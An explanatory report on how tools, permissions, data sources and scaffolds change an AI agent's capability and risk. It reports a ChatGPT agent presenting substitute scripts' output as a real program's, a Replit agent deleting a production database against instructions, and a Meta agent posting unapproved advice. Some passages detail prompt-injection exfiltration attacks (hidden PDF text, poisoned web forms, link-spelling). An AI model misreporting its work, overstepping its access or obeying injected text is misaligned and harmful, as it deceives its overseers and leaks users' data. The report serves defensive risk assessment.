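The study is a fair test of unnecessary tool use but a poor test of whether to give an agent a tool it needs. The benchmarks seldom require outside information, the models were prompted to use tools anyway, and the analysis counted only runs in which they did. The models are also old, and GPT-4 improved on reasoning and programming even under these conditions.

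Newer evidence suggests that a tool can do harm even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions that the models could answer from their own knowledge. The answer rate was 98.2% with no tool available and 63.5% with a related but unnecessary one, although it varied a lot between models. The rate also fell when models rarely called the tool, so unnecessary calls can't fully explain the drop. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* describes one possible reason. When a search returns nothing, a model may report insufficient information instead of using a correct answer from memory. It may also replace correct knowledge with a wrong search result.

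The format of tool calls also reduces performance. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the calling procedure from the benefit of running the tool in *Are Tools All We Need?*. When prompts contained distracting material, the benefit often didn't make up for the loss caused by the calling procedure.

Longer lists also make it harder to choose the right tool, but estimates of the effect differ:

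- In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models lost 9 to 10 points of selection accuracy when the list grew from 10 tools to 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 98.4% to 88.2%.
- *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from short lists of varying length and 87.1% of the time from a fixed list of five.
- *ComplexMCP* (2026) found lower success for several models as irrelevant tools accumulated, whereas *MCPAgentBench* (2025) found only a slight decline.

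Small losses in accuracy add up over a long task. If a task needs five correct choices in a row and the agent can't recover from a mistake, selection accuracy of 98.4% gives a 92% chance of getting all five right, while 88.2% gives a 53% chance. Real agents notice some of their mistakes, so the actual difference is probably smaller.

None of this makes a crowded agent safer. An invoice agent that picks the wrong tool may post a ledger entry when it should have looked one up. Crowding can also cause a test to miss a capability. Suppose the wholesaler adds a code interpreter to an agent that already has 90 tools and finds no improvement. Six months later someone deletes 80 tools that nobody uses, and the agent starts using the interpreter well. This seemingly routine deletion may increase the agent's capability more than the original grant did. A test of a new tool should therefore include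 a run with a short tool list.

### ChatGPT agent and the "High" classification

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined a browser, a terminal for running programs, and connectors to outside data such as a user's Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, which activated stronger safeguards. OpenAI did this as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the "High" threshold of being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

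OpenAI's stated reason for treating the agent as High was improvement in its models rather than the new tools. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and the new one was a little better. OpenAI argued that recent improvements might each look minor but could together cross the threshold.

ChatGPT agent also ran on a new model in the same family as o3, so $M$ and $T$ changed together. The comparisons in the system card partly separate the two changes.

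| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually failed | ChatGPT agent failed them too | Little new knowledge from training |
| 10 biology questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 right, against an average of 1.5 for o3 | Better at finding and combining sources |
| Hacking exercises without browsing | About the same as o3 | Little gain from training alone |
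| Reproducing AI research papers | No gain from browsing, although the papers' code was online | Little gain from the browser alone |
| Simple factual questions, both models browsing | 91.4%, against 95.4% for o3 | No gain from the new model, though OpenAI found flaws in the grading |

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that ran the two biology tests, found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that don't benefit much from retrieving and analysing several sources, and better than o3 on tasks that do. This suggests that the improvement came from the tools and the model's skill in using them rather than from new biological knowledge. The finding is also the most specific support for the claim in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that combining the tools had unlocked entirely new capabilities.

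The evidence is weak, though. SecureBio chose the ten literature questions partly because o3 usually got them wrong, and a model with a 15% chance on each would get four or more right about 5% of the time by luck. OpenAI also doesn't report testing o3 with the full set of tools, or testing the new model without tools on those ten questions. Both tests would be needed to divide the gain between $M$ and $T$. Even then, the division might not mean much, because OpenAI probably trained the new model to use these tools together, in which case most of the gain comes from combining the model with the tools.

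SecureBio's work also shows how a configuration change can spoil a test. ChatGPT agent apparently changed during two other sets of questions. It began answering after a single short step instead of running long sequences of searches and code, and its scores fell below o3's. If the testers had not noticed, they could have reported those scores as a limit on what the product could do.

The launch also brought a drop in refusals of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent refused these tasks 89% of the time, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent. The system card doesn't establish whether the tools or the training caused the drop. For a business like the wholesaler, this drop could matter more than any of the biology results.

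### Which tools are likely to matter most

A new tool is more likely to have a large effect if it returns feedback, can write or execute, is general, or suits the model's training. No study has varied all four properties separately, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement.

There is good evidence that feedback from tools helps. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* compared real tools with placebo tools that looked the same to the model but did not return the useful information. All nine models were better at finding the right file with the real tools, so the improvement came from the information rather than from merely having more tools.

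The effects of a general-purpose tool are hard to list in advance. An agent with a terminal can write its own tools, but a list of its approved tools would show only the terminal. When ChatGPT agent couldn't install a program for designing proteins, it wrote substitute scripts, then presented their output as if it had come from the real program.

The ability to write or execute affects what can go wrong more than it affects test scores. The survey *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) distinguishes tools that compute, tools that perceive and tools that act on their surroundings. A tool for posting ledger entries might not improve the invoice agent's accuracy at all, but it turns a wrong answer into a wrong record. How much damage that does depends on the tool's permissions.

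The hardest thing to judge from a tool's description is how well the tool fits the model's training. *The Tool Illusion* (2026), a study of web agents, found that showing a model how a tool works can offset some of the tool's drawbacks, but only if the model is strong enough to use the information. So the operator has to try the tool with the agent's model.

By these criteria, the wholesaler could add a calculator after a few routine checks. A search tool for the supplier register returns useful information, but it is narrow and read-only, so tests on invoices would probably cover most of its effects. A code interpreter has the first three properties, and many current models are trained extensively to write code, so it needs a new capability assessment even if the wholesaler wants it only to add up columns. A browser also needs one, and another when the base model changes.

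## Widening permissions and connecting data sources

Widening an agent's permissions ($P \to P'$) or connecting a new data source ($D \to D'$) can greatly increase the risk without changing the agent's benchmark score, because the score measures how often the agent succeeds or fails but not the consequences.

Suppose the invoice agent picks the wrong account for a share $e$ of its payments, a clerk catches a share $c$ of those mistakes, and each mistake that gets through costs $L$ on average. Over $n$ payments, the expected loss is

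$$n\,e\,(1-c)\,L.$$

An accuracy test measures only $e$. With 1,000 payments, $e = 0.5\%$, $c = 0.9$ and $L$ = 3,000 euros, the expected loss is 1,500 euros. If the treasurer then lets the agent release payments without a clerk, $c$ falls to zero and the expected loss rises to 15,000 euros, although the agent still scores 99.5% on the test. Fraud raises the loss further, because a fraudster will ask for the largest payment the credential allows instead of an average one.

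Some permissions do affect scores. When Mistral's coding agent, Vibe Code, runs from a script with nobody present, it denies every tool call that needs approval, according to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*. Turning on automatic approval could therefore let it complete a task it had previously failed.

### What a permission covers

Permissions vary in at least five ways. Most of the examples below come from Mistral and from Docker's *Permissions*, which documents a program for running agents. The network example comes from *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection by the software developer Simon Willison.

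| Dimension | Narrower setting | Wider setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing | A Docker agent may read and search files, but not edit them or run shell commands | The operator also allows edits or shell commands |
| Scope of resources | Vibe Code asks before using a file outside the working directory | The user adds more directories that it can use without asking |
| Network access | ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker | The user leaves Lockdown Mode off |
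| Credentials | Vibe Code asks before opening `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords | The user puts such a file on the tool's list of approved paths |
| Approval | In "ask" mode, Vibe Code requires consent before running any tool | In "auto-approve" mode, it runs every call, including shell commands |

Restricting one tool may achieve little if another tool can do the same thing. Docker's read-only example also blocks the shell, since shell commands can change files too. By default, the file tools in Google's coding product Antigravity could not open files on a project's ignore list, but in a demonstration attack the model used a terminal command to read cloud credentials from one of those files. Mistral warns of a similar limit in Vibe Code, whose shell tools check the paths written in a command but not the paths that a script builds.

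Permissions can also widen without anyone editing a rule. A Docker rule that allows `github_get_*` covers every tool whose name begins that way, including any that the GitHub server adds later. The author of a Docker agent can set the default approval mode, which applies if the user hasn't chosen one, so a new version of a downloaded agent could stop asking for approval. Mistral lets a software project supply its own tool permissions and server connections, but only after the user has marked the project's folder as trusted. It advises users to review the project's configuration files the first time and whenever they change, which is a small example of a change triggering reassessment.

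Neither company treats approval rules as a substitute for a sandbox. Docker enforces its rules in the program on the user's side and warns against relying on them to contain an untrusted agent. Vibe Code's "smart approve" mode uses a model to judge which calls are safe, and an approved call runs with all the permissions of the user's account. Operators should confirm that a sandbox is in place before relaxing approval rules on the assumption that it will contain the agent.

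### How much an approval step is worth

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with its coding agent and its API. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many seem to supervise the agent generally instead of approving each step. One user's switch to automatic approval has a specific date, but hundreds of such switches across a large company would look like gradual change.

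Anthropic examined about a million tool calls on its API. Of these, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are fairly reassuring, although 0.8% is still about 8,000 calls. Claude classified the calls and tended to report human involvement where there was none. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can often test and undo a change, whereas a payment to a fraudster is harder to reverse.

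Anthropic has since changed the default, so that from 14 August 2026 new Claude Code sessions on most plans start in "auto mode", which replaces most requests for approval with an automatic check. Anthropic supports the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers, in which one approval request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands.

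Removing a clerk as inattentive as those testers would raise the expected loss by only about 16%, while removing one who catches 90% of mistakes would raise it tenfold. The study probably understates what a clerk can do, because comparing an invoice with a purchase order is a more focused task than approving commands throughout a coding session. The study is also Anthropic's own evidence for a decision it had made. Before relying on the clerk in a safety assessment, the wholesaler should measure $c$ by putting a few forged payments in the clerk's queue.

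Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, because such rules create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The testers' results support that argument. But removing the invoice agent's clerk is a material change, so the wholesaler needs evidence that whatever replaces the clerk works.

### Accidents without an attacker

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live production database, although he had told it to make no changes. His instruction was only text in the agent's input and did not remove the access that allowed the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, which protects live data even when the model disobeys an instruction. In its guidance for businesses, OpenAI calls for access controls that remain effective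 when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

An agent's permissions can also have effects through the people who read its output. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta posted an answer on an internal forum without human approval. An engineer took it for a colleague's advice and followed it, which exposed company and user data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. HackerNoobTips (2026) reports that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, while Evoke Security's *AI Security Risks* reports that Meta found no unauthorised access to the data. Both accounts are second-hand, and Evoke Security is a security vendor. If both are broadly right, permission to post on a forum indirectly gave the agent influence over systems it could not change itself.

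In 2026, AI developers also disclosed that misconfigured network access had let agents under test reach the systems of real organisations.

### What documents add to success

Connecting a data source can give an agent knowledge that its model lacks. *FINANCEBENCH* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this. It gave models 150 questions from a set about the public filings of American companies, and varied their access to the documents. Without any documents, GPT-4-Turbo answered 9% correctly and failed to answer 88% (Slashdot, *GPT and Other AI Models Can't Analyze an SEC Filing, Researchers Find*). It answered 19% correctly when it could search a store of filings (Fortune, 2023), and 79% with almost the whole relevant filing in its prompt (The Decoder).

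The documents clearly helped, and so did the way the model received them. *AgenticRAG* (2026) uses the same number of FinanceBench questions, with 84 filings that average 143 pages, so much of the task is finding the right passage. An operator that connects an archive through a poor search system may see little improvement at first, then a large one after replacing only the search system.

The totals also don't distinguish wrong answers from missing ones, which matters once an agent can act on its answers. In the search test, Meta's Llama 2 and GPT-4-Turbo each got 29 questions right, but Llama 2 gave 104 wrong answers and GPT-4-Turbo only 20, because GPT-4-Turbo more often gave no answer. An agent that posts whatever it finds to a ledger would make about five times as many false entries with Llama 2 as with GPT-4-Turbo.

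These models are long out of date. A newer paper, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent with and without web search on medical and biological questions.

| Question set | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% |
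| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 15.4% | 24.8% |

The agent had little room to improve on MedQA and MMLU. But as with the chemistry simulator, the starting score did not reliably predict the gain. The agent began at almost the same level on Medbullets and MedMCQA, yet search added 3 points on one and nearly 15 on the other.

### Answers that leak from the web

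Leaked answers account for some of this gain. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured this with three of Perplexity's search agents. For about 3.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, each agent retrieved from the Hugging Face platform a copy of the test that included the answers. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions across their tests fell by about 15%.

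If that fall is in percentage points and applies to Humanity's Last Exam, these copies added only about half a point to the overall score. Web search roughly tripled the score of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, so leaks from this one site explain little of its gain. Other websites may also have carried answers. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before the test's release, scores fell but stayed well above those without search. The later pages could have contained leaked answers or useful information, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gain was genuine.

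Wang and colleagues checked for leaked test questions and answers on the web. On MedMCQA, an old and widely copied set of exam questions, the agent found both the question and its answer for 507 of 2,089 questions. It got about 95% of those right and about 85% of the rest. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks added about 2.5 points, a small part of the 15-point gain. The researchers estimated that leaks inflated scores most on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, by 4%. But they detected explicit answers to only three of those 149 questions, which would account for two points at most.

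Even a large number of leaks may barely affect a score if the model already knows the answers. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. More capable agents may be better at finding leaks, though the evidence is thin. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, searched old records of hacking exercises and found that GPT-5 had used a published solution in three cases, o3 in one and the other models in none.

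So a new data source can greatly increase how much an agent gets right, even after allowing for leaks. The wholesaler could still create its own leak if it connects the ledger archive and then tests the agent on last year's invoices, because the agent can look up how the clerks booked them. The test needs invoices whose final entries are not in the archive.

### Who can write to a data source

An agent may read an attacker's instructions in any source connected to it. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the contents of a document, such as an invoice, as one sequence of text, and can't reliably distinguish which parts it should follow. Hiding instructions in such material is called prompt injection. The exposure depends on who can write to the source, which may include people other than its owner.

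| Source for the invoice agent | What it adds | Private data? | Can outsiders put text in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-order archive | Agreed prices and quantities | Yes | Sometimes, through attached quotes |
| Invoice mailbox | The invoices themselves | Yes | Yes |
| Personnel archive | Little for this job | Yes | Yes, through job applications |
| Open web | Exchange rates and company news | No | Yes |

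An attack on Salesforce's AgentForce shows how outsiders can write to an internal system. Companies can use a Salesforce web form to collect potential customers' details and store them in internal records. Researchers put instructions for the agent in this form. When an employee asked the agent about the new customer, it put other potential customers' e-mail addresses in the web address of an image, and loading the image sent them out. Salesforce allowed images only from a list of approved sites, but the registration of one listed domain had expired and the researchers bought it, so the permission had become more dangerous even though the list had not changed.

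### Combinations of access

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the main danger of data theft comes from giving an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send out the private data. Each of the three can be harmless without the others, so a review that looks only at the newest tool or data source may miss the danger.

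Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a limit. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state (for example, by editing a record) or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all of these properties should work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's example is an e-mail assistant that reads a spam message, collects the user's private mail and forwards it to the attacker. The developer could let the assistant read only trusted senders, keep private mail away from it, or require approval before it sends anything. Meta also allows an agent to lose one property and gain another within a session. For example, it could browse the web and then open internal systems,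 if it can no longer communicate outside.

The invoice agent has two of Willison's three ingredients when it enters service. It reads messages from anyone who sends an invoice, and it can see private bank details in the supplier register. It can't send anything out, because a clerk holds every payment. Meta defines the third property more widely, so the agent already has all three under Meta's definition because it posts ledger entries automatically. The wholesaler would therefore need a reliable check on ledger entries as well as payments.

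Now the wholesaler wants to process invoices in foreign currencies and connects the agent to the web to look up exchange rates. The new tool only reads pages, and the agent gets more invoices right. Then a fraudster sends a PDF with hidden instructions in white text on a white background. The agent is to confirm the exchange rate at a certain web address, after adding the names and prices of its five largest suppliers to the end of that address. Opening the page sends the data to the fraudster's server because the request includes the full address, even though nobody gave the agent permission to write or send anything. Abi Raghuram demonstrated a similar attack on Notion's agents in 2025, using hidden text in a PDF and a web search tool.

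A narrower connection would avoid most of this risk. If the tool accepted only a currency and a date and always contacted the same bank, the agent couldn't choose where to send data or add supplier prices to the request. Partial limits are harder to get right. Claude's tool for opening web pages accepted addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, but it also followed links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and instructed Claude to spell out details about the user by following the links. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened.

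Combinations are a useful test for event triggers, but they don't cover every serious risk. Replit's agent needed no hostile text to delete a database, only access to a sensitive system and the power to change it. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a Meta diagram that labels any two properties "Safe". Meta's own text describes the rule more narrowly, as protection against the worst consequences of prompt injection, and warns that it doesn't cover mistakes by the agent or excessive privileges. Starting a new session may not protect an agent that keeps notes, because hostile text could reach the next session through the agent's memory.

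Anthropic has published evidence that models are becoming harder to attack through prompt injection. It commissioned a test of 72 scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If attacks failed this reliably in general, completing the combination would matter much less. But even if none of 72 independent scenarios works, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still work, at 95% confidence, and a real attacker can keep looking for one that does. The result also applies only to those models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could stop a malicious software package that a project's own instructions tell the agent to run.

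## Which changes have shifted capability most

Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5 lengthened METR's time horizon fivefold. Putting the relevant company filing in the prompt raised GPT-4-Turbo's score on financial questions by 70 points. Swapping one mature coding scaffold for another often made no detectable difference. These results come from different tasks and use different units, so they can't show which kind of change matters most. A fair ranking needs experiments that use the same tasks and units and change one part of the configuration at a time, and only a few studies come close to meeting these conditions.

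### Four ways to measure a gain

Percentage points are the usual unit, but the number of points depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. METR's formula shows by how much. For horizons of 60 and 320 minutes, again with $\beta = 1$, it gives these success rates:

| Time a skilled person needs | 60-minute horizon | 320-minute horizon | Gain (points) | Gain (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.4% | 99.7% | +1.3 | +1.67 |
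| 2 hours | 33.3% | 72.7% | +39.4 | +1.67 |
| 24 hours | 4.0% | 18.2% | +14.2 | +1.67 |

Every row describes the same improvement in the model. The older model already succeeds almost every time on one-minute tasks, which leaves little room to do better, and day-long tasks are still too hard for both models.

The log-odds of a success rate $p$ are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. In METR's formula the log-odds equal $\beta \ln(h/t)$, so lengthening the horizon from $h$ to $h'$ adds $\beta \ln(h'/h)$ whatever the length of the task. That makes log-odds a better unit for comparing gains on easy and hard tests.

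Near 0% and 100%, however, log-odds exaggerate noise. If the invoice agent gets 199 of 200 test invoices right instead of 198, its log-odds rise by 0.70. That is 35 times the rise from 100 to 101, though the extra invoice may be luck. At 200 out of 200, the log-odds are infinite.

A time horizon measures strong models better because METR's test includes tasks of many lengths, so a better model still has harder ones to attempt. This works only up to about 16 hours, where METR's tasks run out. A time horizon also requires tasks with a known human working time, so it can't be used to measure a gain on an exam.

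Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a unit that would cover tools, prompts and scaffolds alike. The "compute-equivalent gain" is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If $S(C)$ is the score of a model trained with compute $C$, and a tool lifts the score to $S^*$, the gain is the number $g$ for which

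$$S(gC) = S^*.$$

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published improvements of five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and generated training data. Most helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The review included no new experiments, and the models are long out of date, but it was early evidence that a cheap change after training can help as much as a much larger training run.

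The size of $g$ depends on how fast scores rise with compute. Suppose tenfold compute adds 10 points in the middle of a benchmark's range. A tool that adds 7 points is then equivalent to 5 times the compute. Near the ceiling, where tenfold compute might add only 2 points, a gain of 2.8 points is equivalent to 25 times the compute. A small gain near zero also counts as a large factor if extra compute barely moves scores there. Some gains have no compute equivalent because they depend on information that training can't supply, such as which supplier closed last week.

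No single unit works for every comparison, so a study should report the scores before and after the configuration change and let readers convert them. When either score is within a few points of 0% or 100%, the comparison usually shows whether capability rose or fell, but little about how much.

### Which change gets the credit

Suppose the wholesaler replaces both the base model and the scaffold in one month, and tests all four combinations on the same difficult invoices:

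| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% |
| New model | 55% | 80% |

The new model adds 15 points in the old scaffold and 30 in the new one. Its main effect is the average of the two, 22.5 points. The new scaffold adds 10 points with the old model and 25 with the new one, so its main effect is 17.5. The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one change depends on the other:

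$$(80 - 55) - (50 - 40) = 15 \text{ points}.$$

Together the two changes add 40 points, but how much of the gain is attributed to each depends on the order in which the wholesaler makes them. If it installs the model first, the model appears to add 15 points and the scaffold 25. If it installs the scaffold first, the scaffold appears to add 10 and the model 30. Each result is correct for its own order, but they rank the two changes differently because 15 of the points appear only when both changes are in place.

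Averaging over the two orders gives 22.5 and 17.5, the same as the main effects. Game theorists call this division the Shapley value. It is a reasonable way to share credit, though it describes a step that nobody takes. It also requires a lot of testing when many parts change. If all five parts of a configuration change, there are 32 combinations to test and 120 possible orders.

An interaction can also appear only because of the unit of measurement. Suppose a scaffold raises the old model's success rate from 50% to 80% and the new model's from 80% to 94.1%. In percentage points, it helps the new model less than half as much. In log-odds, it helps both by 1.39, because it quadruples the odds of success each time. In the wholesaler's table, the interaction is still positive in log-odds (0.78), so the new scaffold does help the new model more than the old one.

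### ARC-AGI-3 and the missing fourth cell

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions or a stated goal, so the agent has to work out the rules by playing. People can solve all the games, but the score also depends on how many actions a player needs. OpenAI estimates the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. So a score of 60% doesn't mean an agent solved 60% of the games, and converting it into log-odds gives only a rough guide.

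ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, runs every model in a minimal "Standard" scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% in July, the highest score at the time. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the same scaffold in September. ARC Prize also ran Astra with OpenAI's own context management, in a set-up called the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. Astra's best score rose to 99.9% with this set-up.

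The step from 30.16% to 62.7% overstates the effect of the model a little, because reasoning effort differed. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at its "high" setting, while 62.7% is Astra's score at "max". At the high setting, the results are:

| | Standard scaffold | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.8% | 99.9% |

Switching from Opus 5 to Astra adds about 25 points, and then switching to the Provider Adapter scaffold adds another 45. These gains might differ if the scaffold changed first, but there is no score for Opus 5 with good context management. If that score were 40%, the scaffold would add 10 points and the model 60, whereas at 90% the scaffold would add 60 and the model 10. The order makes no difference only if the missing score is about 75%.

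To fill the cell, ARC Prize would have to use whatever Anthropic provides for the same purpose, because Opus 5 can't use OpenAI's hidden reasoning. The columns would then compare a type of scaffold rather than identical software. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he calls general-purpose API settings fair as long as testers report them and the cost, and rules out software built for the benchmark. He concedes "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings. The Decoder also questions the Standard column, because ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

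Two sets of results suggest different values for the missing score. NVIDIA put Opus 5 in its own agent system, which has persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck, and scored 100% on the 25 public games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar result with Opus 5 and ordinary shell and file tools. If the missing score were also close to 100%, the scaffold would get about 70 points of credit when it came first, and Astra would get none.

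But these systems changed much more than context management. They gave the model tools for writing or running code and were tested on public games, which any developer can study in advance. Strands Agents nevertheless compares its score directly with the 30.16% scored on ARC Prize's unpublished games. NVIDIA, by contrast, warns against treating the gap as a measure of what its system contributed, partly because its run used a different reasoning setting.

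The other hint comes from an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every move. OpenAI kept the reasoning, replaced deletion with summaries, and raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. All four scores in this table are for the max setting:

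| | Standard scaffold | Reasoning kept, history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In this table, the main effect of the model is about 55 points and that of the scaffold is about 30. The rows use different games, but Sol scored only 7.8% on the unpublished set in the Standard scaffold, so the table probably understates what the new model added. Changing the model has the larger effect when starting from Sol, but the comparison starting from Opus 5 depends on a model and scaffold combination for which nobody has reported a score.

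OpenAI ran the Sol test itself and wanted a better score, but the explanation is convincing. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning visible to them, so they have not learned to work in a scaffold that discards it. A model from another developer might lose less performance in such a scaffold.

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without accounting for the change in scaffold, and TNW made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. The 92-point gap reflects both the new model and the new scaffold. When both models use the Standard scaffold, the gap is 55 points, which is still very large.

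The ceiling causes a further problem, visible in Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter | Cost with the Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $23,457 |

In the Standard scaffold, reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points, with an odd dip at "low" that ARC Prize does not explain. With the Provider Adapter, it changes the score by about 3 points. Effort may matter less when the model keeps its reasoning, but the games also leave no room for a difference to show. Effort still seems to have some effect, since the run without reasoning cost about a third more than the run at max.

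ARC Prize's *Results* now lists six models at 96% or above, but still lists Opus 5 at only 30.16%. The benchmark can show that a change has made one of these six worse, but not which of the next improvements is the largest.

### Studies that cross models with scaffolds

Crossing means running every model in every scaffold. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built shared software for doing this at scale. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons, another sign that a setting's effect can depend on the rest of the configuration.

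*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) takes from this leaderboard a complete two-by-two table that compares SWE-agent with the leaderboard's own general-purpose scaffold.

| | SWE-agent | General-purpose scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% | 12% |

Changing the scaffold shifts the success rate by 34 percentage points for both models, and changing the model shifts it by 22 points in both scaffolds. The two effects do not interact when measured in points, so the order of the changes would not matter. In log-odds, the scaffold change lowers GPT-5's success rate more than Sonnet's (1.83 against 1.42), because GPT-5 loses most of its successes when it falls from 46% to 12%.

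*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues from such cases that the choice of scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. The numbers support this when a specialist scaffold with many tools is compared with a generalist one. However, the two models tested were rivals from roughly the same period, so a small model effect is to be expected. The result may not apply when an operator replaces an old model with a new one.

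*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects SWE-bench results for model upgrades within the same scaffold. In one scaffold, upgrading from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. In another, much simpler one, upgrading from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 raised it from 52.8% to 76.8%. Each upgrade added about 24 points.

The survey also shows that the choice of scaffold made less difference with a newer model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores ranged from 33.6% with the worst scaffold to 53.6% with the best. With Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code scored 76.8% and a far more elaborate one 77.6%. The gap shrinks just as clearly in log-odds, from 0.83 to 0.05, so a ceiling on scores can't explain it. One likely reason is that newer models can do what older scaffolds did for them. Another is that the older comparison covers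 more scaffolds, including weak ones, and a range tends to widen as entries are added. The results come from separate submissions, which may also have differed in token budget or number of attempts.

Several 2026 papers use variance decomposition, which divides the total spread of scores among its possible causes. *MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out a balanced version for medical tasks, in which every model runs in every scaffold with the same number of repeats. It splits the variation into four parts (model, scaffold, their interaction, and differences between repeated runs) and defines the scaffold's share as

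$$\frac{SS_H + SS_{MH}}{SS_T},$$

where $SS_H$ is the variation due to the scaffold, $SS_{MH}$ the interaction and $SS_T$ the total. Applied to the four leaderboard scores above, the formula gives the scaffold about 70%. For the wholesaler's hypothetical table it gives 42%. The definition counts the whole interaction on the scaffold's side. If it counted the interaction as the model's instead, the wholesaler's scaffold would get 35%, so a reader has to know which convention a study uses before comparing shares.

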